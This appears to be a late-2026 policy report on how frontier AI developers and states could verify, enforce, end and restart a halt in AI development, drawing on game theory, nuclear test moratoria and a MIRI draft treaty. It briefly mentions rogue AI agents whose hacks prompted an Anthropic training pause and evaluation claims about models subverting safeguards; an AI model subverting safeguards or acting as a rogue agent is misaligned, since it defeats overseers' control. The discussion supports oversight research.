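METR's November report on the pace of research at Anthropic shows how much outsiders may have to take on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful, Infobae reports. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes the work harder to check. He says the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to move faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's embedded team is separate from that investigation but faces a similar conflict between outside checking and commercial secrecy.

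A rival might also doubt METR itself. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but that AI companies give it free access to their models. Olson (2026) writes in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that sceptics in the industry regard METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic as a "non-starter for competitors".

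A halt should be easier to report on than the causes of faster research, because a statement such as "No training run above the agreed size took place this month" reveals few trade secrets. Each developer could also choose some of the evaluators who work at its rivals. These evaluators would have to keep everything except a breach confidential. The developers would need legal advice about this arrangement, since sharing information between competitors carries antitrust risks.

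#### The complaint about Anthropic's delay

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the company had postponed pretraining. Outsiders saw neither the original schedule nor any independent record of the change, and they won't see when the run begins. The blog makes a similar complaint about the 14-day wait before new models help with capabilities research. Amodei's essay does not say that anyone checks the wait, records which jobs used a new model or publishes those records. Anthropic also decides for itself which work is exempt as safety research.

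Anthropic stopped some training for several weeks over the summer, but this became public only when the company later revealed it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). A rival willing to match the pause couldn't have done so at the time, because it didn't know about it.

METR's embedded staff may be able to see Anthropic's training schedule and the jobs running on its computers. If so, they could answer much of the complaint by issuing a short statement in which they gave the original start date, confirmed that pretraining of the next model had not begun, and promised to announce when it did. Without such a statement, a rival that made its own halt conditional on Anthropic's would have to rely on Anthropic's own assurance that it had halted.

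### How soon others must detect a breach

A developer loses by cheating on a halt if it gains less before detection than it loses afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma from the worked game, a developer gets 80 by racing alone, 60 if both halt and 20 if both race. If these amounts build up evenly over a year, a developer that cheats gains an extra 20 a year until its rival notices. If the rival then resumes too, the cheater gets 40 a year less than it would have under the halt, until the halt was due to end.

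If the cheat starts with a year of the halt left, eight months of secret work gain it about 13, and the four remaining months of open racing set it back by the same amount. Cheating therefore doesn't benefit it if it is caught within eight months. The time limit for detection falls to two months if the cheat starts with three months left, and to about 20 days with one month left. Cheating becomes more tempting as the end approaches because the cheat has less of the halt to lose, so inspectors should visit increasingly often.

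Inspectors also need a good chance of finding the breach in time. If each monthly inspection has a 25% chance of finding it, a cheat has a 10% chance of escaping detection for eight months. If each inspection has a 5% chance, the cheat's chance of escaping detection for that long rises to 66%.

#### Breakout time

This calculation assumes that the honest developer can still respond effectively. *Breakout time* is how long a party that secretly resumes development needs to gain an advantage the others cannot undo. If nobody stops the cheating party within that time, it may never suffer the loss that was supposed to deter it.

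Nuclear inspectors can estimate how long a state would take to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and set the frequency of inspections accordingly. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse say that no comparably mature science exists for AI, because capabilities can improve unexpectedly and the relationship between training compute and performance is poorly understood. The members of a halt would have to choose a cautious estimate of the equivalent time for AI.

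Suppose they choose 16 weeks. The table shows how long they might take to respond to a breach that began just after an inspection.

| Step | Slow response | Fast response |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next inspection | 4 weeks | 1 week |
| Analyse the evidence | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Decide what to do | 6 weeks | 1 week |
| Restart the honest developers' work | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Total | 21 weeks | 13 weeks |

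In the slow case, the members detect the breach after seven weeks, well before the breakout time, but respond too late. Most of the improvement in the fast case comes from agreeing on the response in advance. If AI doubles the speed of research and so shortens a 16-week breakout time to eight weeks, even the fast response fails.

Developers could shorten the last step by keeping staff and computers ready to resume. But this would also let a developer that cheated resume faster, which might shorten the breakout time. Chips that blocked forbidden training would avoid this problem, if they existed and worked, because they would prevent the cheating run and honest members wouldn't need to catch up.

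### False alarms

Frequent inspections can also produce more false alarms. An inspector might mistake a large customer's job for a training run, or an employee might misunderstand an experiment. If each of five developers independently has a 1% chance of setting off a false alarm each month, the chance of no alarm in a year is 0.99^60, or about 55%. A halt that ended at the first alarm would have about a 45% chance of collapsing within a year, and about a 70% chance within two years, even if nobody cheated.

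If cheating is rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose that in any month there is a 0.2% chance that a particular developer is cheating, and that inspectors catch half of the cheats but also wrongly flag 1% of compliant developers. An alarm about that developer then has only a 9% chance of being correct.

A second, independent check that confirms 80% of real breaches and only 10% of false alarms would raise the chance that a confirmed alarm is correct to about 44%. It would also cut the chance of a confirmed false alarm among the five developers within a year from 45% to 6%. But the two checks together would catch 40% of cheats a month instead of 50%, and the second check would delay confirmation. These numbers are invented, but the same trade-off affects any system in which honest developers greatly outnumber cheats.

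### What to do after an alarm

| Response | If the alarm is false | If the breach is real |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone resumes at once | The halt collapses for no reason | The cheat's rivals can begin to catch up immediately |
| Proportionate steps | The halt survives with some disruption | The cheat may lose its advantage, but capabilities may advance |
| An inquiry first | The accused can clear itself | The cheat gains time unless its work stops meanwhile |
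| Outside penalties | An innocent company may suffer | Other members can remain halted |

**Immediate resumption** needs no court and gives each member some protection against falling behind. In the prisoner's dilemma, fear of this response may be what keeps everyone cooperating. But any false alarm could end the halt, and a developer that wants to leave can end it by accusing someone else. Resuming also increases the danger, because more developers are then racing.

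The threat to resume isn't always believable, either. In the worked game's harmony case, where a catastrophe would do the most harm, a developer does better to remain stopped even if its rival races. A rival that knows this can cheat without fearing that the developer will resume. The threat therefore fails when the honest developer considers AI most dangerous, and the halt then needs another way to deter cheating.

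**Proportionate steps** match the response to the breach. A missing record might lead to extra inspections, while six weeks of secret training might allow each of the other members to train for six weeks before everyone stopped again. This would limit the cheat's advantage, but after two such breaches in a year, every member would have spent about three months of a twelve-month halt developing AI. The members could instead require the cheat to delete the new model and stay idle for longer than the rest. But inspectors would struggle to confirm that no copy remained, and the cheat's researchers would keep what they had learned.

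An inquiry can prevent a halt from collapsing by mistake, but it uses up breakout time. In the investigation of July's Hugging Face attack, for example, three outside researchers initially had two days at OpenAI and eventually six, Mother Jones reports. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. The findings appeared about six weeks after the attack. An inquiry into a secret breach might take longer, because the company could have more reason to conceal evidence.

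The members can reduce this drawback by requiring the suspected work to stop during the inquiry. If that work is forbidden anyway, an innocent developer loses little by complying. The terms should also give inspectors immediate access to logs and count a refusal as a breach, since otherwise a guilty developer could block the inquiry.

**Outside penalties** let compliant developers maintain their halt. A government could fine the developer that broke its commitment or forbid it to sell the new model, suppliers could withhold chips, or a trustee could keep its deposit. These penalties can deter a developer even when its rivals wouldn't carry out a threat to resume. But a government may have no authority over a foreign developer, and a company that expects to control the whole market may accept almost any fine. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse also warn that a catastrophe could make penalties imposed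 after a breach irrelevant, which is their main argument for chips that prevent one.

These responses work best in sequence. In the example above, an alarm with a 9% chance of being correct justifies freezing the suspected work and starting a short inquiry, but not ending the halt. A confirmed alarm, at 44%, might justify restrictions that the members could reverse if the developer turned out to be innocent. Fines and forfeited deposits should require stronger evidence. The others should resume development only if inspectors find that the breach is continuing and nobody can stop it within the breakout time. The members should agree on these steps and their deadlines before the halt begins. Some states have cheated for years on arms treaties they had signed, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons, so signing the agreement should not count as evidence that the accused is complying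 with it.

### Ending a halt

Anthropic will decide for itself whether its security and alignment work is good enough for it to begin pretraining in January, and OpenAI set itself a similar test for ending its September pause. Self-assessment is natural in a unilateral halt, but in a joint halt each member has a commercial interest in the decision to resume. A leader with expensive idle chips may want to resume early, while a follower may want to prolong the halt if its terms allow it to catch up.

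If any member can end the halt, the most impatient one decides when it ends, whereas requiring everyone to agree lets a single member prolong it. Among five members, requiring four to agree to resume would avoid both problems, but those four might vote to resume for their own profit. An independent panel should therefore have to confirm first that the safety conditions have been met. Olson notes that evaluators whom everyone considers independent will be hard to find, because many safety organisations employ former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic or accept free use of those companies' models. To form the panel, the developers and several governments could each nominate experts, and each developer could reject a limited number of the others' nominees.

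#### Evidence for resuming

A date is easy to check, but reaching it doesn't show that development has become safe. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI examines four:

- training did not reward models for subverting safeguards
- strong tests do not provoke such subversion
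- models have not attempted it during internal use
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

A panel could require that claims like these be met before development resumes. But the claims concern existing models, and the next training run may produce a model that behaves differently. The panel could therefore allow the first run in stages, with tests at set points, and keep the authority to stop the run if a claim fails.

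Lifland doubts that today's science of risk assessment can avoid contested judgements about which models are too dangerous. Mowshowitz asks who will audit the risk reports and decide whether they are good enough. Given these doubts, it is important to decide in advance what happens if the panel can't reach a conclusion. If the halt lapses automatically, developers can end it by producing confusing evidence. If it continues automatically, it could last for years without anyone having chosen that. A reasonable compromise is to extend it by a fixed period, say three months, each time and require the panel to publish its reasons and list the evidence it still lacks.

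#### Avoiding a rush

During a halt, developers may keep buying chips, collecting data and planning experiments. If permitted research continues at 40% of its normal speed through a nine-month halt, each developer will have 3.6 months' worth of normal progress to put into its first new training run. If they all start on the same day, capabilities could advance suddenly, just when each developer has the most reason to cut corners to get ahead.

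The members could limit the surge by raising the computing limit in steps, for example from half the pre-halt level to three-quarters after two months and to the full level two months later. The limits would have to cover research as well as large training runs, or developers could use their idle chips for experiments. The AI Futures Project favours limits on computing for AI research partly because it distrusts the alternative of having regulators judge whether each more capable model is safe enough.

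Waiting periods would also slow the restart. Lifland estimates that requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for capabilities research would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain. They assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement, however small.

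A gradual restart also makes cheating near the end of the halt less tempting. If everyone can return to full speed on 1 June, a developer that secretly restarts on 1 May gains a month's lead when its rivals can no longer punish it by ending the halt. If the limits rise slowly and inspectors stay until the last one is lifted, the other members can still respond by delaying the next increase in the cheat's limit.

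## Halts between states

A government can order the companies on its own territory to halt, but it has to persuade or pressure other governments to do the same. Several states have tried persuasion by stopping first, before anyone had signed an agreement. Most of these halts involved nuclear weapons.

| What stopped | Condition | What rivals could check | Response | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet, American and British nuclear tests, 1958–61 | The other side also refrains | Atmospheric tests and larger underground ones | All three stopped for almost three years | The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 |
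| American atmospheric tests, June 1963 | Other states also refrain | Nearly all atmospheric tests | The Soviet Union signed a treaty eight weeks later | The treaty replaced the promise |
| American biological weapons, 1969 | None | Very little | The Soviet Union signed a ban but secretly expanded its programme | The United States never resumed, and Russia admitted the Soviet programme in 1992 |
| Soviet nuclear tests, 1985–87 | The United States joins, though Soviet leaders extended the halt without this | Most tests | The United States kept testing | The Soviet Union resumed after almost 19 months |
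| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | None for the main American withdrawals | Little | The Soviet Union announced similar steps after eight days | No formal end |
| American nuclear tests, 1992 | From late 1996, no other state tests | Most tests | Russia had already stopped, but China and France tested until 1996 | The halt lasted more than thirty years |

### The test halts of 1958 and 1963

In March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, but reserved the right to resume if the United States and Britain carried on. It had just finished a large series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one, so Washington dismissed the offer as propaganda. In August, when the American series was nearly over, President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks were due to open, if the Soviet Union stopped too. The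 Soviet Union resumed testing before that date and exploded two more bombs in early November. Eisenhower could have treated these explosions as a breach, but he kept to the halt, and none of the three powers tested again for almost three years.

The commitments became looser. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower let the formal American promise lapse and said only that he would give notice before resuming tests. The Soviet government promised not to test unless the West did. On 30 August 1961 it announced that it would resume, blaming tension over Berlin and tests by France, which had never joined the halt. It exploded a bomb two days later and carried out more than fifty tests by early November, so it must have been preparing while the halt was in force. The United States resumed small underground tests within about two weeks, but needed until April 1962 to begin a major atmospheric series.

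During the halt, American scientists at Los Alamos also ran dozens of "hydronuclear" experiments, each of which released less energy than a pound of TNT. The US government did not count these as tests. An AI halt that stopped large training runs but allowed small experiments would leave similar room for interpretation.

On 10 June 1963, President Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. He risked little, because the country had finished a large atmospheric series the previous autumn and could continue underground. Earlier talks on a complete ban had repeatedly stalled over inspections on Soviet soil. A ban that left out underground tests did not need those inspections, because other states could detect atmospheric tests from outside Soviet territory. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the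 Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. They then tested underground for decades, so the treaty reduced radioactive fallout much more than it slowed weapons development.

### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, regardless of what other countries did. His advisers thought that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack and that American research was showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. By 1973 the United States had destroyed its stockpile.

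The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The convention did not provide for inspections, and Soviet leaders soon expanded their secret programme under Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. Biopreparat eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist defected in 1989.

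Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. Nixon had ended the US biological weapons program, but Soviet officials had no way to confirm it. A genuine unilateral halt may therefore fail to reassure a rival if nobody can check it.

### From Gorbachev's halt to the American one

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He said the halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined. The Reagan administration refused, saying it needed tests for as long as it relied on nuclear deterrence. Gorbachev extended the halt several times anyway. In 1986 he let scientists working with an American environmental group install seismometers near the main Soviet test site. The United States carried out more than twenty tests during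 the halt, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

Gorbachev made the kind of promise that this report's first section recommends. He stopped first and kept the right to resume if the United States continued. The promise limited his losses, as intended, but it did not change American policy. The seismometers may have had a more lasting effect, because they weakened the argument that nobody could verify a test ban.

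On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and destroy them, and would remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships. After the failed coup in Moscow the previous month, he feared that the Soviet Union might lose control of its own short-range weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar withdrawals on 5 October, without a treaty or inspections. American officials later complained that Russia had not fully carried out its pledges, but they had no agreed way to check.

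On 5 October, Gorbachev also announced a one-year halt to nuclear tests, which Russia kept extending. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law that stopped American tests for nine months, allowed a small number until September 1996, and then banned them unless another state tested. President Clinton conducted none of the permitted tests. In July 1993 he said he expected other countries to refrain too, but he extended the American halt even after China tested that October. If he had resumed testing in response, the negotiations for a complete ban, which began in January 1994, might have failed. The resulting treaty has never legally taken effect, but the halts have largely held.

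### What the cases support

These six cases don't show how often unilateral halts succeed. People remember them partly because they led to treaties or scandals, and leaders choose to stop when they have little to lose. The Soviet Union in 1958 and the United States in 1963 had each just finished a series of tests. Nixon gave up weapons that his generals hardly wanted. The rival's response is also hard to attribute to the halt. Gorbachev had his own reasons to secure short-range weapons in 1991, and might have withdrawn many of them even if Bush had said nothing.

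In 1985 and 1991, whether the rival already wanted the result seems to have mattered more than verification. The United States didn't follow the Soviet test halt of 1985, although outsiders could check it fairly well. Both sides made the withdrawals of 1991 even though outsiders could hardly check them. In terms of the worked game, a first move can start cooperation in a stag hunt, but it doesn't persuade a rival that prefers to continue.

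Verification mattered more for what happened afterwards. The Soviet Union had to end the 1958 halt openly because it couldn't hide nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but it secretly made anthrax for nearly two decades. Large AI training runs are also hard to hide, because they need conspicuous facilities. Algorithmic research is closer to biological weapons work, which fits into ordinary-looking laboratories and uses methods that also have peaceful purposes.

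The nuclear cases are also less encouraging for an AI halt than they look. When Kennedy stopped atmospheric tests, the United States had more than 25,000 nuclear warheads, so a Soviet breach could have improved Soviet weapons but could not quickly have removed the American ability to retaliate. A state that halts AI development keeps its existing models, but these may not protect it against a rival that secretly builds superintelligence. Test bans cost governments and their contractors money, whereas an AI halt would affect companies on which much of the stock market depends. A state that deletes a model may also keep a copy, which makes deletion less final than destroying a warhead.

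### Osgood's small steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for using unilateral moves in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it *graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction*, or GRIT. A state takes a series of small conciliatory steps under several rules:

- It announces each step in advance and explains that the step belongs to a policy of reducing tension.
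- It invites the rival to respond but does not demand a particular response.
- It carries out the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything.
- It chooses steps that the rival can observe, and continues for some time without a response.
- It takes larger steps if the rival responds, and keeps enough military strength to defend itself if the rival takes advantage.

A GRIT step is unilateral, but the size of the next step depends on the rival's response. This addresses the deadlock in which each side waits for the other, and it limits what the first mover can lose. If a state starts with a two-week halt and doubles the length after each response, it risks only two weeks before it learns whether the rival is interested. After three responses, its next halt will last sixteen weeks.

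The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought that events in 1963 broadly followed Osgood's plan. After Kennedy's speech, the two governments set up a hotline, signed the test ban and agreed on grain sales. But the Cuban missile crisis the previous October had frightened both, and they might have made these deals without any plan. The psychologist Svenn Lindskold and his colleagues found that announcing conciliatory moves and then carrying them out increased cooperation in laboratory versions of the prisoner's dilemma, though the players faced no risk of permanent defeat.

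For AI, the hard part is finding a step that is small enough to be safe but large enough for a rival to take seriously. Osgood assumed that a state could absorb a failed step because its nuclear deterrent remained intact. A two-week stop is safe for a state with a six-month lead, but a rival may dismiss it as public relations. A 60-day halt to training runs above a stated size, with dates and power records that the rival could check, would be harder to dismiss and would still leave the leading state ahead.

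### A draft agreement to stop

The most developed proposal for a joint halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop work towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, but let people keep using today's AI. They say the halt could last for decades.

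#### What it would stop

The draft limits training by the total number of calculations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval, and inspectors monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the agreement would forbid training another model on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose cautious limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and too high a limit could be disastrous.

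Better algorithms would gradually weaken any fixed limit on computation. If researchers halved the computation needed for a given result every eight months, then after two years a training run at the limit would achieve what once took eight times as much computation. The draft therefore also restricts research that advances AI towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. These restrictions are meant to be narrow, and the draft compares them to existing limits on nuclear and chemical weapons research. But restricted AI research would be harder to identify than nerve gas research, because a method that makes a medical model train faster would probably do the same for a frontier model.

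#### Who must join and how they would check

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would take the nearest Chinese company about six months to catch up. If China joined but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore propose that the two countries found the agreement and then bring in as many others as possible. The two countries would offer security and access to computing for permitted uses, and could impose economic sanctions on countries that refused to join.

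The agreement would have an initial participation threshold of two states, with almost universal membership as the goal. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing Executive Council. Keeping the council small would let it react quickly to new technology, but with two members, neither could outvote the other if they disagreed about lifting the halt.

Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips, using sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips to confirm what they were being used for. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

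The cap fits the training limits fairly well. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second in low-precision training. Sixteen H100s would reach the monitored threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴. A hundred such clusters could in principle reach 10²⁴ in a week, although they would lose much of their speed if they had to exchange data over the internet. Inspectors would have to detect groups of small clusters working together, as well as large clusters.

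Scher and colleagues believe a determined coalition could "sufficiently suppress" AI development in countries outside the agreement so that it posed no threat. Sanctions might work against a country that depends on imported chips, but the coalition might have to consider force against one that already had enough. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an air strike. An agreement that ultimately depends on such strikes could cause a war, so its members would need very good evidence before striking.

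#### The costs

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI, give up America's technological lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also concede that inspections could expose secrets and that the agreement would create some openings for authoritarian government, though they think fewer than the present race does. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and don't expect developers to learn how to control superintelligence in time.

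The paper also acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. It describes the agreement as technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but warns that further advances could weaken it. AI research has accelerated since then, and existing models can do more of the research that the agreement would have to prevent. The appendices describe how governments could build up to the full agreement in stages, which seems a more realistic way to begin.

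### Slowing down without an agreement

A state that only wants to pace development may not need a treaty. The ChinaTalk essay on Chinese AI concludes that the United States could regulate its own industry and probably stay ahead, partly because followers depend on copying. It also notes that each further step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. Giving up some computing power therefore slows progress less than it might seem.

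Suppose American laboratories have sixteen times as much computing power as Chinese ones, or four doublings, and each doubling is worth the same amount of progress. If the American laboratories gave up half their computing power, they would still be three doublings ahead. ChinaTalk thinks China would be about thirteen months behind if it couldn't follow American work closely. If the full advantage is worth thirteen months, giving up half the computing power would shorten the lead by a little over three. These figures are rough, but they suggest that a moderate unilateral slowdown would reduce the American lead far less than a complete halt would.

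Amodei wants American developers to slow down first and also says that "global pacing will require cooperation with China" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*, 2026). He wants the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips so that the United States has a longer lead to use for safety work. MIRI's proposal needs China as a partner from the beginning, whereas Amodei's first steps would work even if China refused to cooperate.

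The choice between slowing and stopping depends mainly on how long safety work will take. If developers need one more year, a slowdown can give them the time, and society gets the benefits of AI sooner than under a halt. If they need twenty, a slowdown that gains one year only delays the danger. Scher and colleagues object that having regulators supervise each step wouldn't be enough, because regulators don't know how to align superintelligence either. A slowdown does have an advantage under this uncertainty, because governments could adopt it now and stop completely if the evidence got worse, provided they kept the legal power and the inspectors to do so.

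### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe how states could restrain one another without making promises. They expect that if one state bids for dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

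Sabotage could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If these failed, a rival might attack the power supply or bomb the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the leading states are already vulnerable to such attacks, and that they should make the threat more stable by explaining which actions would provoke an attack. They also suggest building data centres away from cities, and allowing some inspection so that a rival doesn't attack a harmless project by mistake.

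In the worked prisoner's dilemma, a state gets 80 if it races alone and 60 if both halt. Suppose successful sabotage reduces the 80 to 20. If sabotage has a one-in-three chance of success, racing alone is worth 60 on average, the same as halting together, and if the chance is any higher, the state does better to halt. The threat of sabotage can therefore be enough even if sabotage might fail, but the rival has to be willing to carry it out.

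That willingness is doubtful, because an attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, and a government may hesitate to risk that over a training run whose result nobody can predict. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states can't see a rival's progress well enough to know when to act, so they may wait too long for clear evidence or act early and attack ordinary research. David Abecassis, who also worked on the MIRI draft, concluded in 2025 that MAIM needs earlier and clearer red lines to deter anyone.

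Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the idea that year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They think that spies can give states useful warning and that the alternatives are worse. A treaty also needs a response to cheating, and states would consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it. But a threat of sabotage encourages the target to hide and disperse its work. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret effort to build a bomb. An AI project is easier to disperse than a reactor, and once training has finished, the developer can quickly copy the model to many places.

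Sabotage would be less dangerous as a last resort within an agreement. Inspectors could first establish that a state had broken an explicit limit, and the state would have a chance to stop. Without an agreement, each government would set its own limit and judge its own evidence.

### American and Chinese positions in late 2026

In a May 2025 interview, Vice President Vance wondered whether China would pause if the United States did, but he did not say that the United States would stop if China agreed. In September 2026, he asked why leading AI companies wanted the government to regulate them and called for rules that address the risks while keeping the United States ahead of China, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026).

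Asked about the calls for a slowdown after Amodei's September essay, President Trump said that the United States was leading and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that he also described the campaign as a conspiracy that benefits China, and that European governments said halting AI was not an option. House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium because he thought America would lose its competitive edge, according to Qi (2026) in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*.

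China's government did not welcome Amodei's proposal either. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry called for open and inclusive development and said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and quoted Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, who said no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026) reproduces his comment.

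Vance expressed the same suspicion about China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Los Angeles Times that, from Beijing's perspective, it is unclear what cooperation on frontier safety would mean while the United States limits China's access to computing power. Chinese officials do take some of the risks seriously. The head of the Ministry of State Security, for example, has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage them.

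#### The dialogue and the incident channel

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their announcements were nearly identical, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), but the White House referred to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the president's preferred term, and China's State Council to an "AI Dialogue". The White House also promised the next exchange by November, while the State Council promised it in November.

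On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could help with a later halt, because both governments would need to recognise the same warning signs. Either country could also use the channel to tell the other about a dangerous capability it had found. But neither government has said such a warning would oblige it to stop anything.

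Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. This extends a November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control.

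The agreement on military decisions restricts how the two countries use AI but doesn't limit how capable they make it. It would also be very hard to verify, since an outsider can't easily tell whether a human officer made a decision or merely approved a computer's recommendation. But it shows that each leader is willing to endorse a limit if the other does too and neither has to give up much.

Their broader positions remained far apart. Trump told the APEC leaders that AI had some "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI [superintelligence]" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Xi has asked for more international governance, but mainly to spread access through open-source models and support for developing countries. Those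 policies could make a halt harder, because more countries could build on advanced models.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in foreign data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The restriction was poorly timed by Osgood's standards, because a hostile move just before the talks made any conciliatory one less believable. But it might also preserve the lead that would allow the United States to slow down safely. The United States can try to protect its lead while also making conciliatory moves, but it can't expect China to treat the restriction as a sign of goodwill.

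### Has either government offered a conditional halt?

As of early December 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly offered to stop frontier development if the other does. Vance came closest on the American side when he asked what China would do, but he made no promise. Xi called for coordination without naming any work that China would give up. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes promises of greater cooperation on AI in Shenzhen, but no major breakthrough.

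A real offer would specify which work must stop, when and for how long, and what each side could inspect. The United States might, for example, suspend all training runs above a stated size for 60 days and extend the halt if China did the same. To give China a further reason to accept, the United States could also suspend the new restriction on rented chips as long as inspectors confirmed that Chinese companies were using them only to run existing models. If the halt collapsed, China could use the rented chips for training, but they would be easier to cut off than chips China owns.

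Trump would find a small step of this kind easier than a treaty, which needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Bush needed no such vote in 1991 because he commanded the weapons he was withdrawing. A president doesn't command private AI companies, though, so Trump would need their consent or a law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* said makes it harder for him to deliver what he promises Xi. The new Congress could also include lawmakers who are more willing to regulate AI than he is.

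The two presidents planned to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The main unresolved issues were tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce, which expires on 10 January.
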